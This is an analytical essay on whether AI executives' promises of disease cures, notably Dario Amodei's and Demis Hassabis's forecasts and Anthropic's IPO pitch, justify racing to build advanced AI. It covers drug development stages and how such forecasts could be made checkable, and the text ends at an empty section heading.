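# Disease cures and scientific discovery as a justification for racing to advanced AI

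## The argument and the background needed to judge it

The heads of several leading AI companies say that advanced AI will cure most serious diseases, perhaps within a decade. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told investors in November 2026 that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than ten years, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Executives also bring up the hope of cures when they ask for electricity and data centers (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI) and when they argue about regulation. There it serves as an argument for speed, which in full goes roughly like this:

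1. Advanced AI will cure major diseases soon.
2. The cures depend on building that AI quickly.
3. The lives saved outweigh the risks and costs of building it quickly.
4. Therefore companies should build fast, governments should help to supply the power, and nobody should stand in the way.

People rarely state all four lines together. Sam Altman came close in *Abundant Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing, AI might work out how to cure cancer, and concluded, "so let's go build." The bluntest version comes from an opponent, the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry. Introducing an April 2026 podcast, the center said that if superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking) really can cure cancer, then anyone who slows it down is "essentially letting people die." The center thinks the promise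 is false and the race dangerous. Racing here means developing more capable AI as fast as possible because rivals are doing so, with less caution as a result.

Any of the three premises can be false while the other two are true, and evidence for one is mostly useless for judging the others. Whether AI will cure diseases soon is a question about biology and medicine. Laboratory results, trials in patients and, eventually, death statistics can help answer it, but a model's score on a mathematics test is only weak evidence.

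Even if AI does bring cures, they might arrive nearly as soon if companies built it more slowly, or if the same money went into smaller medical models and better patient data. Testing that requires comparing the race with its alternatives, so a single medical success isn't enough evidence. Amodei himself wrote in 2024 that many of AI's benefits seem inevitable, because market forces drive them, unless the risks derail everything. If he is right, caution would delay cures but not prevent them. People would still fall ill or die during the delay, possibly in very large numbers.

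The third premise compares that number with the chance of serious harm from AI built in haste. Evaluating it requires estimates of risk and a judgment about how much danger some people may impose on everyone to save others, so clinical data cannot settle it. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. She would nonetheless "wait a little longer for a cure" if waiting let society approach AI more carefully, the news site Transformer reported in August 2026. Other patients may choose differently, but her view shows that someone with much to gain from a cure can still oppose rushing.

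Someone can accept all three premises and still reject parts of the conclusion, because it combines several policies. Amodei, the most prominent writer to make the promise, does not conclude that nobody should stand in the way of AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) calls for mandatory outside testing of the most capable AI models and for government power to block unsafe ones, while also asking drug regulators to move faster.

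### Who makes the promise and who disputes it

Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he has published the most detailed case for the promise. Demis Hassabis co-founded the laboratory that is now Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told CBS News that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle, a software company that builds data centers for AI, and has promoted the idea of AI-designed cancer vaccines. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta and funds the research organization Biohub with his wife, Priscilla Chan. According to Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), the couple originally aimed to help scientists "cure or prevent all diseases this century."

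Their critics agree on less than one might expect. The fullest reply is *AI vs Cancer* (2026) by Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against racing to superintelligence. She argues that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does, though she is enthusiastic about AI built for particular medical jobs. In *F Cancer* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of her essay but not all of it. Some people who use AI to develop treatments also dislike the slogan. Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotech company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people do it.

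Nearly everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. The executives sell AI, Javorsky's employer wants limits on it, and biotech founders compete with AI companies for some of the same investment.

### How a treatment reaches patients

Much of the disagreement about how soon AI could cure diseases is about what has to happen between a good idea, such as a drug for one type of pancreatic cancer, and a patient getting better.

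Drug discovery begins with a target, usually a protein that the disease depends on. Suppose a team notices that a tumor's cells make one protein in unusually large amounts. The protein may be driving the tumor, or it may be a harmless by-product. To find out, the team blocks it in cells and then in animals, and checks whether the tumors stop growing.

If they do, the team needs a molecule that attaches to the protein and disables it. Javorsky compares the molecule to a key and the protein to a lock. Chemists can tell from the protein's shape whether the keyhole is open and what might fit. The molecule must also survive in the body, reach the tumor and leave healthy tissue mostly alone. Chemists make and discard many versions before they settle on one.

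Animal tests come next. *The Drug Development Process*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, says that laboratory and animal tests answer basic questions about safety. Researchers also use animals to see whether a drug works, but they often draw the wrong conclusion. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that many drugs that clear tumors in mice do little for people. The imaginary drug does well in mice, which is enough to justify a trial in people but not to show that it will work in them.

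Trials in people come in three phases:

- **Phase 1** tests safety. Doctors give a small group the drug, usually raising the dose step by step. For a cancer drug the volunteers are generally patients.
- **Phase 2** looks for signs of benefit, such as shrinking tumors, in a larger group with the right type of cancer.
- **Phase 3** tests benefit in large groups, usually by assigning patients at random to the new drug or to the best existing treatment.

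Every trial has an endpoint, the outcome it measures. For this drug, the endpoint patients care about most is survival, which researchers can measure only by waiting. To get results sooner, they can instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor size or the level of some substance in the blood. But a surrogate can mislead, because a drug may shrink tumors without lengthening anyone's life. Researchers learn which surrogates to trust from trials that followed patients long enough to measure survival too.

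If phase 3 goes well, the company sends its data to the FDA, whose reviewers examine all of it and approve or reject the drug. They may also ask for more analysis or entirely new studies, and the University of Florida's *Drug Development Overview* notes that the developer can give up at that point. The FDA keeps monitoring a drug after approving it, because some harms appear only once many more people take it.

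The last stage is uptake. Doctors have to prescribe the drug, someone has to pay for it, and patients have to live near a hospital that can give it. According to Javorsky, CAR-T, a therapy that reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer, can cost more than $400,000. She also points to new antibiotics that did well in trials and then stalled, because doctors hold such drugs in reserve and the companies could not expect enough sales. Amodei is more optimistic in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thinks medical advances, once developed, generally do get used, more reliably than many other technologies. Both can be right, since effective drugs do tend to find a market in rich countries, but the antibiotics show that a drug can fail for lack of buyers before it reaches wide use.

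An "AI-discovered drug" is one for which AI did most of the work of finding the target or designing the molecule, though counts of these drugs use different thresholds for how much is enough. The label describes only the start of drug development, so a drug can qualify and still fail in phase 2 trials.

### What "cancer" and "cure" mean

Even if the imaginary drug worked perfectly, it would help people with one type of pancreatic cancer and might do nothing for leukemia. Transformer counts more than 200 diseases under the name "cancer", which affect different cells and parts of the body. In all of them, cells multiply when they should not. Even a single tumor varies from one region to the next and keeps changing, so a drug may kill most of its cells and leave behind the few that resist it. Sickle cell disease is a simpler problem because one known genetic fault causes it, so researchers know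 what to target.

The claim that "AI will cure cancer" is therefore a couple of hundred predictions, and some may come true long before others. Amodei allows for this, calling cancer probably the hardest major disease to eliminate and expecting that some rare types may persist.

"Cure" is just as ambiguous. The imaginary drug treats cancer if it gives patients eight more months. It cures cancer if the tumors vanish and never come back, which nobody can be sure of until years have passed. It prevents cancer if healthy people at high genetic risk take it and the disease never forms, but that does nothing for those who already have it. Lower mortality is different again because it describes a whole population. Deaths from a cancer can fall because of cures, but also because treatment holds the disease off until patients die of something else, or because fewer people smoke.

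Amodei predicts that Alzheimer's will be preventable, but he warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. He expects better treatment for diabetes and heart disease, and he thinks cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. Even if all these forecasts came true, a person who has Alzheimer's today might not recover.

Loose use of the word "cure" also muddles the skeptics' case. Javorsky says that medicine has yet to cure any complex chronic disease, while Amodei says that CAR-T has already largely cured some types of leukemia. Much of their apparent disagreement about the facts depends on whether cancer counts as one disease or as 200.

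### Specialized models and frontier AI

"AI" covers two different things in this debate. One is the specialized model, which does a single scientific task. The best-known example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system behind Hassabis's Nobel Prize. It takes the sequence of building blocks that make up a protein and predicts the three-dimensional shape the protein folds into. It has done this for more than 200 million proteins, according to Fortune (2026). AlphaFold's makers had unusual advantages, because biologists had spent decades filling a public database with measured protein shapes, the question had a definite kind of answer, and laboratories could check the predictions. Other specialized models look for breast cancer in mammograms or predict whether a new compound will be toxic. They also learned from large collections of past cases with known answers.

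Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that build them. A single model can summarize papers, write software, suggest experiments and do many tasks unrelated to medicine. The promise of cures mostly concerns what future models may be able to do. Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He describes it as a "virtual biologist" that chooses the questions, invents new methods, and runs experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants, and he objects to treating it as a tool for analyzing data.

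His best example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that researchers adapted from a natural defense system in bacteria. He writes that scientists had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. More good minds might have found this use sooner, and a model that only predicts protein shapes could not have found it. This is a serious reason to want general AI. Javorsky answers that research already has more scientists than its lab space and experiment budgets can support. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026) reports her further point that AI, however clever, cannot analyze patient data that nobody collected.

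Amodei and Javorsky both use AlphaFold as evidence for their side. Amodei calls it a proof of principle but concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Javorsky says that the promise of superintelligence gets its credibility from small models like this one. Her argument is stronger on this point, because AlphaFold shows what AI can do with a well-measured problem in biology but provides little evidence about whether medicine needs a race to build ever more capable general models.

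The distinction between the two kinds is not clean, however, because a frontier model can operate a specialized model or write the code for a new one, and Google develops both. When someone credits "AI" with a medical advance, it helps to know which kind was used and when. In August 2026, some people in the technology industry cited a Moderna cancer vaccine as an example of AI discovering vaccines. Moderna had used machine learning to develop it, but as Transformer pointed out, trials in patients had begun before ChatGPT existed.

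## How to turn a promised cure into a claim that can be checked

"AI will cure cancer" could mean a new leukemia drug in 2030 or the end of the disease in 2090, and the speaker could claim to have been right either way. Five questions bring out what such a promise commits someone to:

1. What outcome? A good answer names the diseases, says whether the promise is to cure, treat or prevent them, and picks a number that health agencies already publish, such as deaths per 100,000 people.
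2. By what date?
3. Counted from when? "Within ten years" usually means ten years from today, but some forecasters start the clock at a future event.
4. Under what condition? Forecasters may fairly assume that no world war intervenes. Whatever they assume, other people need some way to tell whether it held.
5. With what part played by AI? Medicine improves every year anyway, so some of the progress would have come without AI.

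Most public promises answer one or two of these. Amodei's 2024 essay answers more, so it makes a good first case.

### *Machines of Loving Grace*

The central forecast, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century", is that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, typically a tool such as gene editing or genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. He is very skeptical that a century of progress could happen in one year.

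As an outcome, "50 to 100 years of progress" is hard to check. It compares the future with a world without powerful AI, which nobody will get to observe. Amodei suggests picturing "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts", which conveys the scale but gives no way to count. His forecasts for particular diseases are more useful:

| Area | Forecast | Limits Amodei admits |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving germs, such as drug-resistant strains in hospitals, may hold out |
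| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and a safer successor to CRISPR may cure most of it in living people | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may be the last to go |
| Alzheimer's | A good chance of prevention by fairly simple means, once scientists understand the cause | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
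| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatments for most conditions, including depression and schizophrenia | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |
| Lifespan | Doubles to about 150 years | Nobody may know within the 5 to 10 years whether it has happened |

The cancer forecast is the most precise. Amodei notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and concludes that human scientists are on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. "Most" is right, since at 2% a year the death rate would be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100. But the 95% fall he forecasts would take nearly 150 years at that pace. To happen in ten years, it would require the death rate to drop by about 26% every year. Amodei may have good reasons to expect more than the trend, since he is especially hopeful about drugs that stop tumors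 at a very early stage. Still, the 95% forecast could fail even if AI did compress a century of ordinary progress into a decade.

The claim also needs to specify where it applies. Amodei thinks maybe half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. If only half of the benefits arrive, cancer deaths in those countries can hardly fall by 95%, so the 95% figure makes most sense as a forecast for rich countries.

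The lifespan forecast also extends a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years during the 20th century, and another doubling would bring it to 150. Amodei concedes in a footnote that nobody can observe a 150-year lifespan within a decade. He hopes researchers will find reliable biological markers of aging, which would work as a surrogate endpoint. Until someone specifies which marker should change and by how much, nobody can show after ten years that the forecast was wrong.

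The timeline for these predictions starts when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 Amodei thought that could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he set the question aside in his essay. Parts of his definition of powerful AI are easy to observe, such as whether a model can prove unsolved theorems. Others require judgment, such as whether it writes "extremely good novels" or outdoes the most capable people at everything they can do through a computer. Amodei doesn't specify a test for powerful AI or say who would declare that it has arrived, so an optimist and a skeptic looking at the same models could disagree by years about when the timeline began.

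He does offer one set of dates, though. He wrote that if powerful AI came early, the whole list might come true 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036.

More recently, he has counted from the present instead. *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he said in an August 2026 post that AI could help cure most human diseases in the next five to ten years. That also gives 2031 to 2036, so he has not pushed back his deadline in two years, which counts in his favor. But the outcome he predicts has become vaguer, because "help cure most diseases" has replaced a list of separate forecasts with separate limits.

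Amodei repeated the forecast in September, when he shared the news that Anthropic's model Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in a huge DNA database. The system resembles CRISPR, but the company's experts do not know what it does, as Bassi reported in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026). This time he added a condition. He said the goal sounds hard to reach but may be possible if AI can play a part at every stage of biomedical research, according to the Chinese news site Sina in *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). The condition is demanding, and if AI were kept out of a single stage, such as running clinical trials, he could say that nobody had tested the forecast.

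In the essay, Amodei describes a world in which "everything goes right" and calls his forecasts guesses, which makes a missed forecast easier to excuse. But his prediction of 5 to 10 years already allows for the usual obstacles, including slow experiments, poor data and clinical trial bureaucracy, so he could not fairly blame slow experiments if cancer were still common ten years after powerful AI arrives.

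*Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's response to Amodei's essay, describes how slow laboratory work is. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about ten cents, but it stopped falling around 2020. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, hundreds of genes have unknown functions. McCarty thinks biologists need much faster experiments and better data before they can fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, as Amodei forecasts, and he is not convinced that a lack of AI is what holds those improvements back. Amodei expects powerful AI to find ways around such limits over time. Anyone checking the forecast can test this disagreement early by tracking prices and experiment times, which should improve well before cancer deaths fall.

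Amodei envisions AI as a "virtual biologist," so a minor contribution from AI would not support his claim. His 2% figure also provides a baseline. If cancer death rates keep falling by 2% a year, they will be about 18% lower in ten years anyway, so only a steeper fall would be evidence for his claim.

### Hassabis on *60 Minutes* and afterwards

In April 2025, an interviewer for the CBS program *60 Minutes* asked Hassabis whether AI could end all disease. According to Business Today (2025), he replied, "I think that's within reach," and added, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." Fanatical Futurist (2025) quotes more of the interview, including his statement that "one day maybe we can cure all diseases with the help of AI."

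Hassabis's prediction is broader than Amodei's because it covers every disease, but he did not say whether he meant that cures would exist or that people would stop falling ill. The predicted date is about 2035, with some leeway because he said "or so". The period is counted from the interview, which is a clearer starting point than the one in Amodei's essay.

Hassabis attached no condition to his prediction, but it may depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he also predicted that AGI was five to ten years away. If ending disease requires AGI, his dates leave at most five years to do it once AGI arrives, and possibly no time at all. If it doesn't, much of the progress would have to come from specialized models like AlphaFold. His answer fits both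 readings, which have very different implications for how much frontier AI matters.

The hedges also make the claim hard to check. "Maybe" could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. "I don't see why not" means only that Hassabis knows of no decisive obstacle, which people can also say about many things that never happen. CBS News kept some of this caution, writing that the end of disease "could be within reach", but dropped the "maybe" and the "or so". The description of Nickson's *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), a video interview with Hassabis, goes further, saying he believes that AI "will help cure every disease on Earth within a decade."

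Hassabis's later statements are mostly looser. In February 2026 Fortune referred to his "15-year timeline" for using AI to solve "everything else", meaning science in general. Later, at a Stanford event reported in McDowell (2026), he said that the industry must stop talking "in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer." He also complained that some of his peers are "way too certain" in their claims, and suggested that raising money may be one motive. In August he wrote that AI should prove its value by helping to "finally cure diseases like cancer", but that statement includes no date.

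One of his claims is much easier to check. He told *60 Minutes* that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. At Stanford he added that the cost might fall to tens of millions of dollars or less. The comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same stages. Comparing ten years that include human trials with a few weeks that don't would make AI look far better than it is. In November 2026 his own drug company, Isomorphic Labs (2026), reported good results before human testing and said that it was moving its first programs "towards clinical trials". This is little evidence of how fast it designs molecules. But if its first trial begins in 2027, eight years will remain in the decade he gave on *60 Minutes*, and that drug would be one treatment for one disease.

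### Are the promises just marketing?

Alan Jacobs, a writer who blogs as ayjay, called Hassabis's August statement "the sales pitch of a con man". He wrote that he will change his mind when he sees AI make any progress against any disease, even short of a cure. He doubts the statement mainly because he thinks big technology companies have cared so little about people's well-being that their promises are worth nothing.

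A more precise version of the charge, which does not depend on anyone's character, is that the promises are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible event would show them to be wrong. If the deadline is counted from the arrival of powerful AI, someone disappointed in 2040 may be told that powerful AI only arrived in 2035. Constantin reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026) that Anthropic's pitch to investors included the phrase "if we do this right", and any failure could count as proof that somebody did it wrong. "Help cure" is the vaguest phrase, since an AI that drafted the paperwork for a successful trial would have helped. A company that talks this way gets the investment or goodwill immediately, can take credit for any medical advance, and never has to admit a failure.

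One answer is that conditional forecasts are common and reasonable. A doctor may tell a patient that an infection will clear up in ten days if he takes an antibiotic. The doctor is wrong if the patient takes it and stays ill, but the prediction is untested if he never takes it. Amodei's essay makes the same kind of forecast. Someone who is unsure when powerful AI will arrive, but has a view about what would follow, should keep those two forecasts separate, and a single calendar date would combine them. The essay also includes a figure, 95%, that could turn out to be badly wrong, which an empty slogan would not. Its hedges may also simply be honest. Amodei wrote that his list "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details", and most critics would like him less if he had claimed to be sure.

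This answer works when people can check the condition without looking at the result, as the doctor can by counting the pills. Observers can partly check whether powerful AI has arrived, and could check this much better if Amodei named a test. But nobody can tell whether the industry "did it right" without seeing how things turned out, so no evidence could count against a forecast that depends on that condition.

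According to Constantin, former German health minister Karl Lauterbach made the opposite complaint, calling the ten-year timeline in Anthropic's pitch impossible. A claim cannot be both impossible and unfalsifiable, so it helps to go through the claims one at a time.

Amodei's cancer forecast can be checked. He wrote only that the reductions he described "seem possible", but if cancer deaths had fallen by just 30% ten years after a starting date he accepted, few people would say he had been right. A weaker form of his forecasts for infectious and genetic disease can also be checked, since researchers could count the diseases that still lack a good treatment. The Alzheimer's forecast is borderline, because he wrote that prevention would come "eventually". The lifespan forecast can't be checked for now, and neither can the headline claim about 50 to 100 years of progress, which nobody knows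 how to measure.

The pitch to investors is easier to check than one might expect. Amodei named four diseases and a deadline of less than ten years, and the phrase "if we do this right" came in his next sentence, about an "age of miracles". If large numbers of people still die of cancer in late 2036, he will have been wrong. His milder statement that AI could "help cure" most diseases is easier to believe and much harder to refute. Hassabis's answer on *60 Minutes* can't be checked as a forecast, because "maybe" and "I don't see why not" are compatible with any outcome, but his claim about how long it takes to design a drug can be.

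A statement that fails this test may still be sincere and may even come true. The failure matters when the speaker wants something in return, such as money or lighter regulation, because nobody can ever show that the promise was broken.

### Two promises rewritten

Amodei's statement from August 2026, that AI could help cure most human diseases in the next five to ten years, might become:

> By the end of August 2036, at least 11 of the 20 diseases that killed the most Americans in 2025 will have either an FDA-approved treatment that leaves 80% of patients free of the disease two years after treatment ends, or an approved preventive that cuts new cases by 80%. In each of the 11, AI will have found the target or designed the molecule.

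Amodei has not agreed to these numbers, and he might reasonably want different ones. "Most" now means 11 out of 20, counting each type of cancer as a separate disease. Prevention counts because he predicts it for Alzheimer's. "Help" now means a specific job that AI either did or did not do. The two-year wait makes the real deadline earlier, because the patients whose results prove the cure must finish treatment by August 2034, and the drug must exist well before then.

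Hassabis's answer on *60 Minutes* needs a probability as well:

> There is at least a 50% chance that by the end of April 2035 the age-adjusted worldwide death rates from cancer, heart disease, Alzheimer's and malaria will each be less than a tenth of their 2025 levels, and that drugs or vaccines designed with AI will account for most of the fall.

Four diseases stand in for "all disease", since nobody can check thousands of them. Adjusting for age keeps an aging population from hiding real progress. Because the test uses death rates, "within reach" has to mean cures that patients get, not just cures that exist. A 50% forecast can miss without being unreasonable, but listeners learn from it what the speaker believes and can weigh it against his record on other forecasts. A 5% chance might still justify a large research budget, but a legislator deciding how much risk to accept in exchange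 would want to know if Hassabis put the chance that low.

The last clause, about AI's share of the credit, would cause the most arguments in 2035. Epidemiologists would have to estimate how far death rates would have fallen without the new drugs, and they would not all agree. Anyone who makes or accepts such a forecast should decide in advance who will make that estimate.

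## Promises of cures in fundraising and public relations

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. After one day of trading, the company was worth $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). A company going public usually makes its case to investors in a prospectus, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and in a roadshow, a round of presentations to possible buyers. Anthropic mentioned cures in both, but in noticeably different words.

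### The roadshow video and the founders' letter

The bolder version was Amodei's forecast, in a 42-minute roadshow video released on November 10, that cancer and three other kinds of disease would soon be "relics of the past". The forecast takes up a few seconds of the video. Anthropic's web page for the offering divides the video into 11 chapters, on subjects such as computing, business customers and the financial model. No chapter title mentions disease, though one names the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb.

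Amodei also gave investors a reason to connect the benefits of AI with Anthropic in particular. TechSpot quoted him as saying that the company that handles the risks well will have "the license to operate that society trusts". This pitch links safety to cures by implying that society will let only a trusted company, which Anthropic hopes to be, build the technology that ends disease.

Anthropic's seven founders were more careful in their letter to investors, published two weeks earlier with the original filing. Turner (2026) reproduced the main passages in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*. The founders believe that AI will greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's and several other kinds of disease. They also wrote that AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach" if people manage it well.

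Amodei's statement in the video includes a deadline, unlike the founders' statements. A disease that is a relic of the past no longer hurts anyone, whereas a cure within reach may not have entered its first trial. The lists of diseases also differ. The founders included rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases, many of which have a known cause. They left out mental illness, which Amodei named in the video and which has no similarly simple target for treatment.

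The founders' examples of what Anthropic has already done are more modest. According to *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026), they wrote that its work can cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". That is useful, but the trial itself may have taken years. They also mentioned a discovery by Claude, apparently the CRISPR-like enzyme system, that "might" become a gene-editing tool. In a separate update on October 27, Anthropic announced research partnerships with six organizations that develop medicines, and its own drug programs, some for rare childhood diseases. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that the company acknowledged most of this work was still preclinical.

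A prospectus must also list risk factors, meaning anything that could seriously hurt the investment. Anthropic's take up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They include Amodei's reputation, the loss of key staff, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

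These warnings are mostly about danger, but they also affect the promised cures, because the founders said the cures depended on good management. Anthropic tells investors that its models may improve too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures, and that accidents or new regulation could follow. If that happened, the founders' condition would not be met.

Companies that only develop drugs tend to be blunter about whether their drugs will succeed. Absci, which uses AI to design antibodies, warns investors that drug development is "inherently uncertain" and that regulators may never approve any of its candidates. Any drug that Claude helps to design faces the same risks.

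### How doctors and drugmakers responded

Lauterbach was one of many medical critics who called the ten-year timeline impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects reactions from social media, and the most informative are from people who like AI. Eric Topol, a prominent medical researcher, described himself as very optimistic about AI in health care but thought the goal was unattainable. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, pointed out that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. He thinks AI could realistically help turn advanced cancer into a chronic condition like HIV, which would be a great medical achievement but would still fall short of Amodei's forecast.

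Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, wrote that ending these diseases within a decade would be amazing but was "not likely", because most of biology is still unmapped and randomized trials in people take a long time. He expects steady, incremental progress. He had been harsher in March, calling general-purpose models "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). He preferred narrow models trained on scientific data. Models have improved a great deal since March, so that complaint may be out of date, but better models alone do not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for years.

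Ricks does not oppose AI, since Lilly uses AlphaFold and is building a $1 billion drug discovery laboratory with the chipmaker Nvidia. Lilly also sells drugs for some of the diseases that Amodei expects to disappear. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, is in a similar position. He told the Wall Street Journal that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies and that none had independently produced a working drug. Leiden's "complete BS" comment was about a different claim, that AI could cure 90% of diseases in seven years.

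Marcus went further and compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos said it could run many blood tests on a few drops of blood. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. The journalist Charlotte Alter asked what the difference was, if both were describing something that might be possible one day. The main difference is that Holmes misled investors about what her machines could already do, while Amodei made a prediction. At about the same time, his company was telling investors that most of its drug research had not reached human testing. Amodei may be badly wrong, but the comparison needs evidence that he lied, and Marcus offers evidence only that the forecast is unrealistic.

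Constantin turned to the founders' letter for Anthropic's side of the argument. The letter mentions work with the World Health Organization and drug companies, but since it came out before the video, it does not answer the critics' point about trials. Amodei came closer in his 2024 essay, where he argued that much stronger AI would change how biologists find treatments and how fast they can test them, so the length of past trials is a poor guide. That is a serious argument, but his timeline started with the arrival of powerful AI, whereas the video's timeline had already begun.

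### Cures as a remedy for public distrust

In a post on X on August 15, three months before the video, Amodei explained why such promises no longer work. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He called saying that AI will cure cancer "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and said most people found it deceptive, whereas "actually curing cancer" would work. Constantin (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that his company was expected to list within weeks, at a price that depended largely on future achievements.

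In August, Amodei said that repeating the forecast would not win people over, but he did not withdraw it, so the November video was not a reversal. The video was aimed at investors, who buy shares because of what they expect a company to do, and he understandably thought the forecast would be better received by them. He must also have known that the public would hear it, since Anthropic put the video on an open website.

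On August 11 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic was privately telling potential investors that its work in health care and biology would improve public opinion of AI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism* summarized the report and listed the worries behind it, including cheaper Chinese models and growing opposition to data centers. If the report is right, Anthropic presented its medical work as valuable partly because it would make the rest of the business easier to run.

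Lloyd Price, who advises on mergers of digital health companies, called the strategy "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" in Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix*. He thinks real medical advances could make people see AI as an essential public utility, and that health care would give AI companies another source of revenue. But he said he keeps hearing people ask which breakthrough has led directly to a new drug.

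It is unclear whether the promise of cures changes anyone's mind about AI. The Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Years of talk about cures have not made AI popular, but opinion might have been even worse without it. The survey also does not establish whether most people find the promise deceptive, as Amodei believes. A proper test would tell one random group about possible cures before asking about AI, and ask a second group the same questions without the preamble.

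Amodei's remedy, actually curing cancer, may not be enough either. An OpenAI employee replied to his post that drug companies constantly produce medical advances and are still among the least trusted businesses. She wrote that people also judge them on prices, lobbying and who shares in the gains. The comparison is good, but people who distrust drug companies mostly take their medicines anyway, so a cure might make people glad that AI exists without making them trust the company that built it.

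### Other money raised with the help of cures

Anthropic's offering was far larger than what companies raise specifically to develop drugs. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth about $60 billion. It sold more shares than that, at a higher price. Hassabis's company Isomorphic Labs had recently raised $2.1 billion when Axios wrote about it in August. Iambic, which also designs drugs with AI, raised $150 million in its October IPO, as Bell (2026) reported in *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public*.

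The two companies' investors are also paying for different things. Isomorphic's investors are funding drug development and will probably lose money if the drugs fail. Anthropic's investors are buying a share of a company that, without having cured any disease, took in $17 billion in one quarter, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that companies like Anthropic go public because of the cost of training models. Someone who buys the shares to speed up a cancer cure is therefore mostly paying for general-purpose AI, and has to believe that cancer research needs it.

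OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it finished restructuring its business into a more conventional company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI announced at the same time that the foundation would commit a total of $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to protection against the risks of AI. This gave the company an answer to critics who thought a charity was giving up too much. Unlike Amodei's promise, this one is about spending, so anyone can eventually check it by adding up the grants, even if none of them leads to a cure. But the foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so its ability to pay depends on how well the AI business does.

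OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also predicted in early November 2026 that AI would make significant progress in biology and health, including in treating diseases, within 12 to 18 months, and that it could eventually make death a choice, according to TechSpot. OpenAI, too, was preparing to go public.

### Why such promises carry little legal risk

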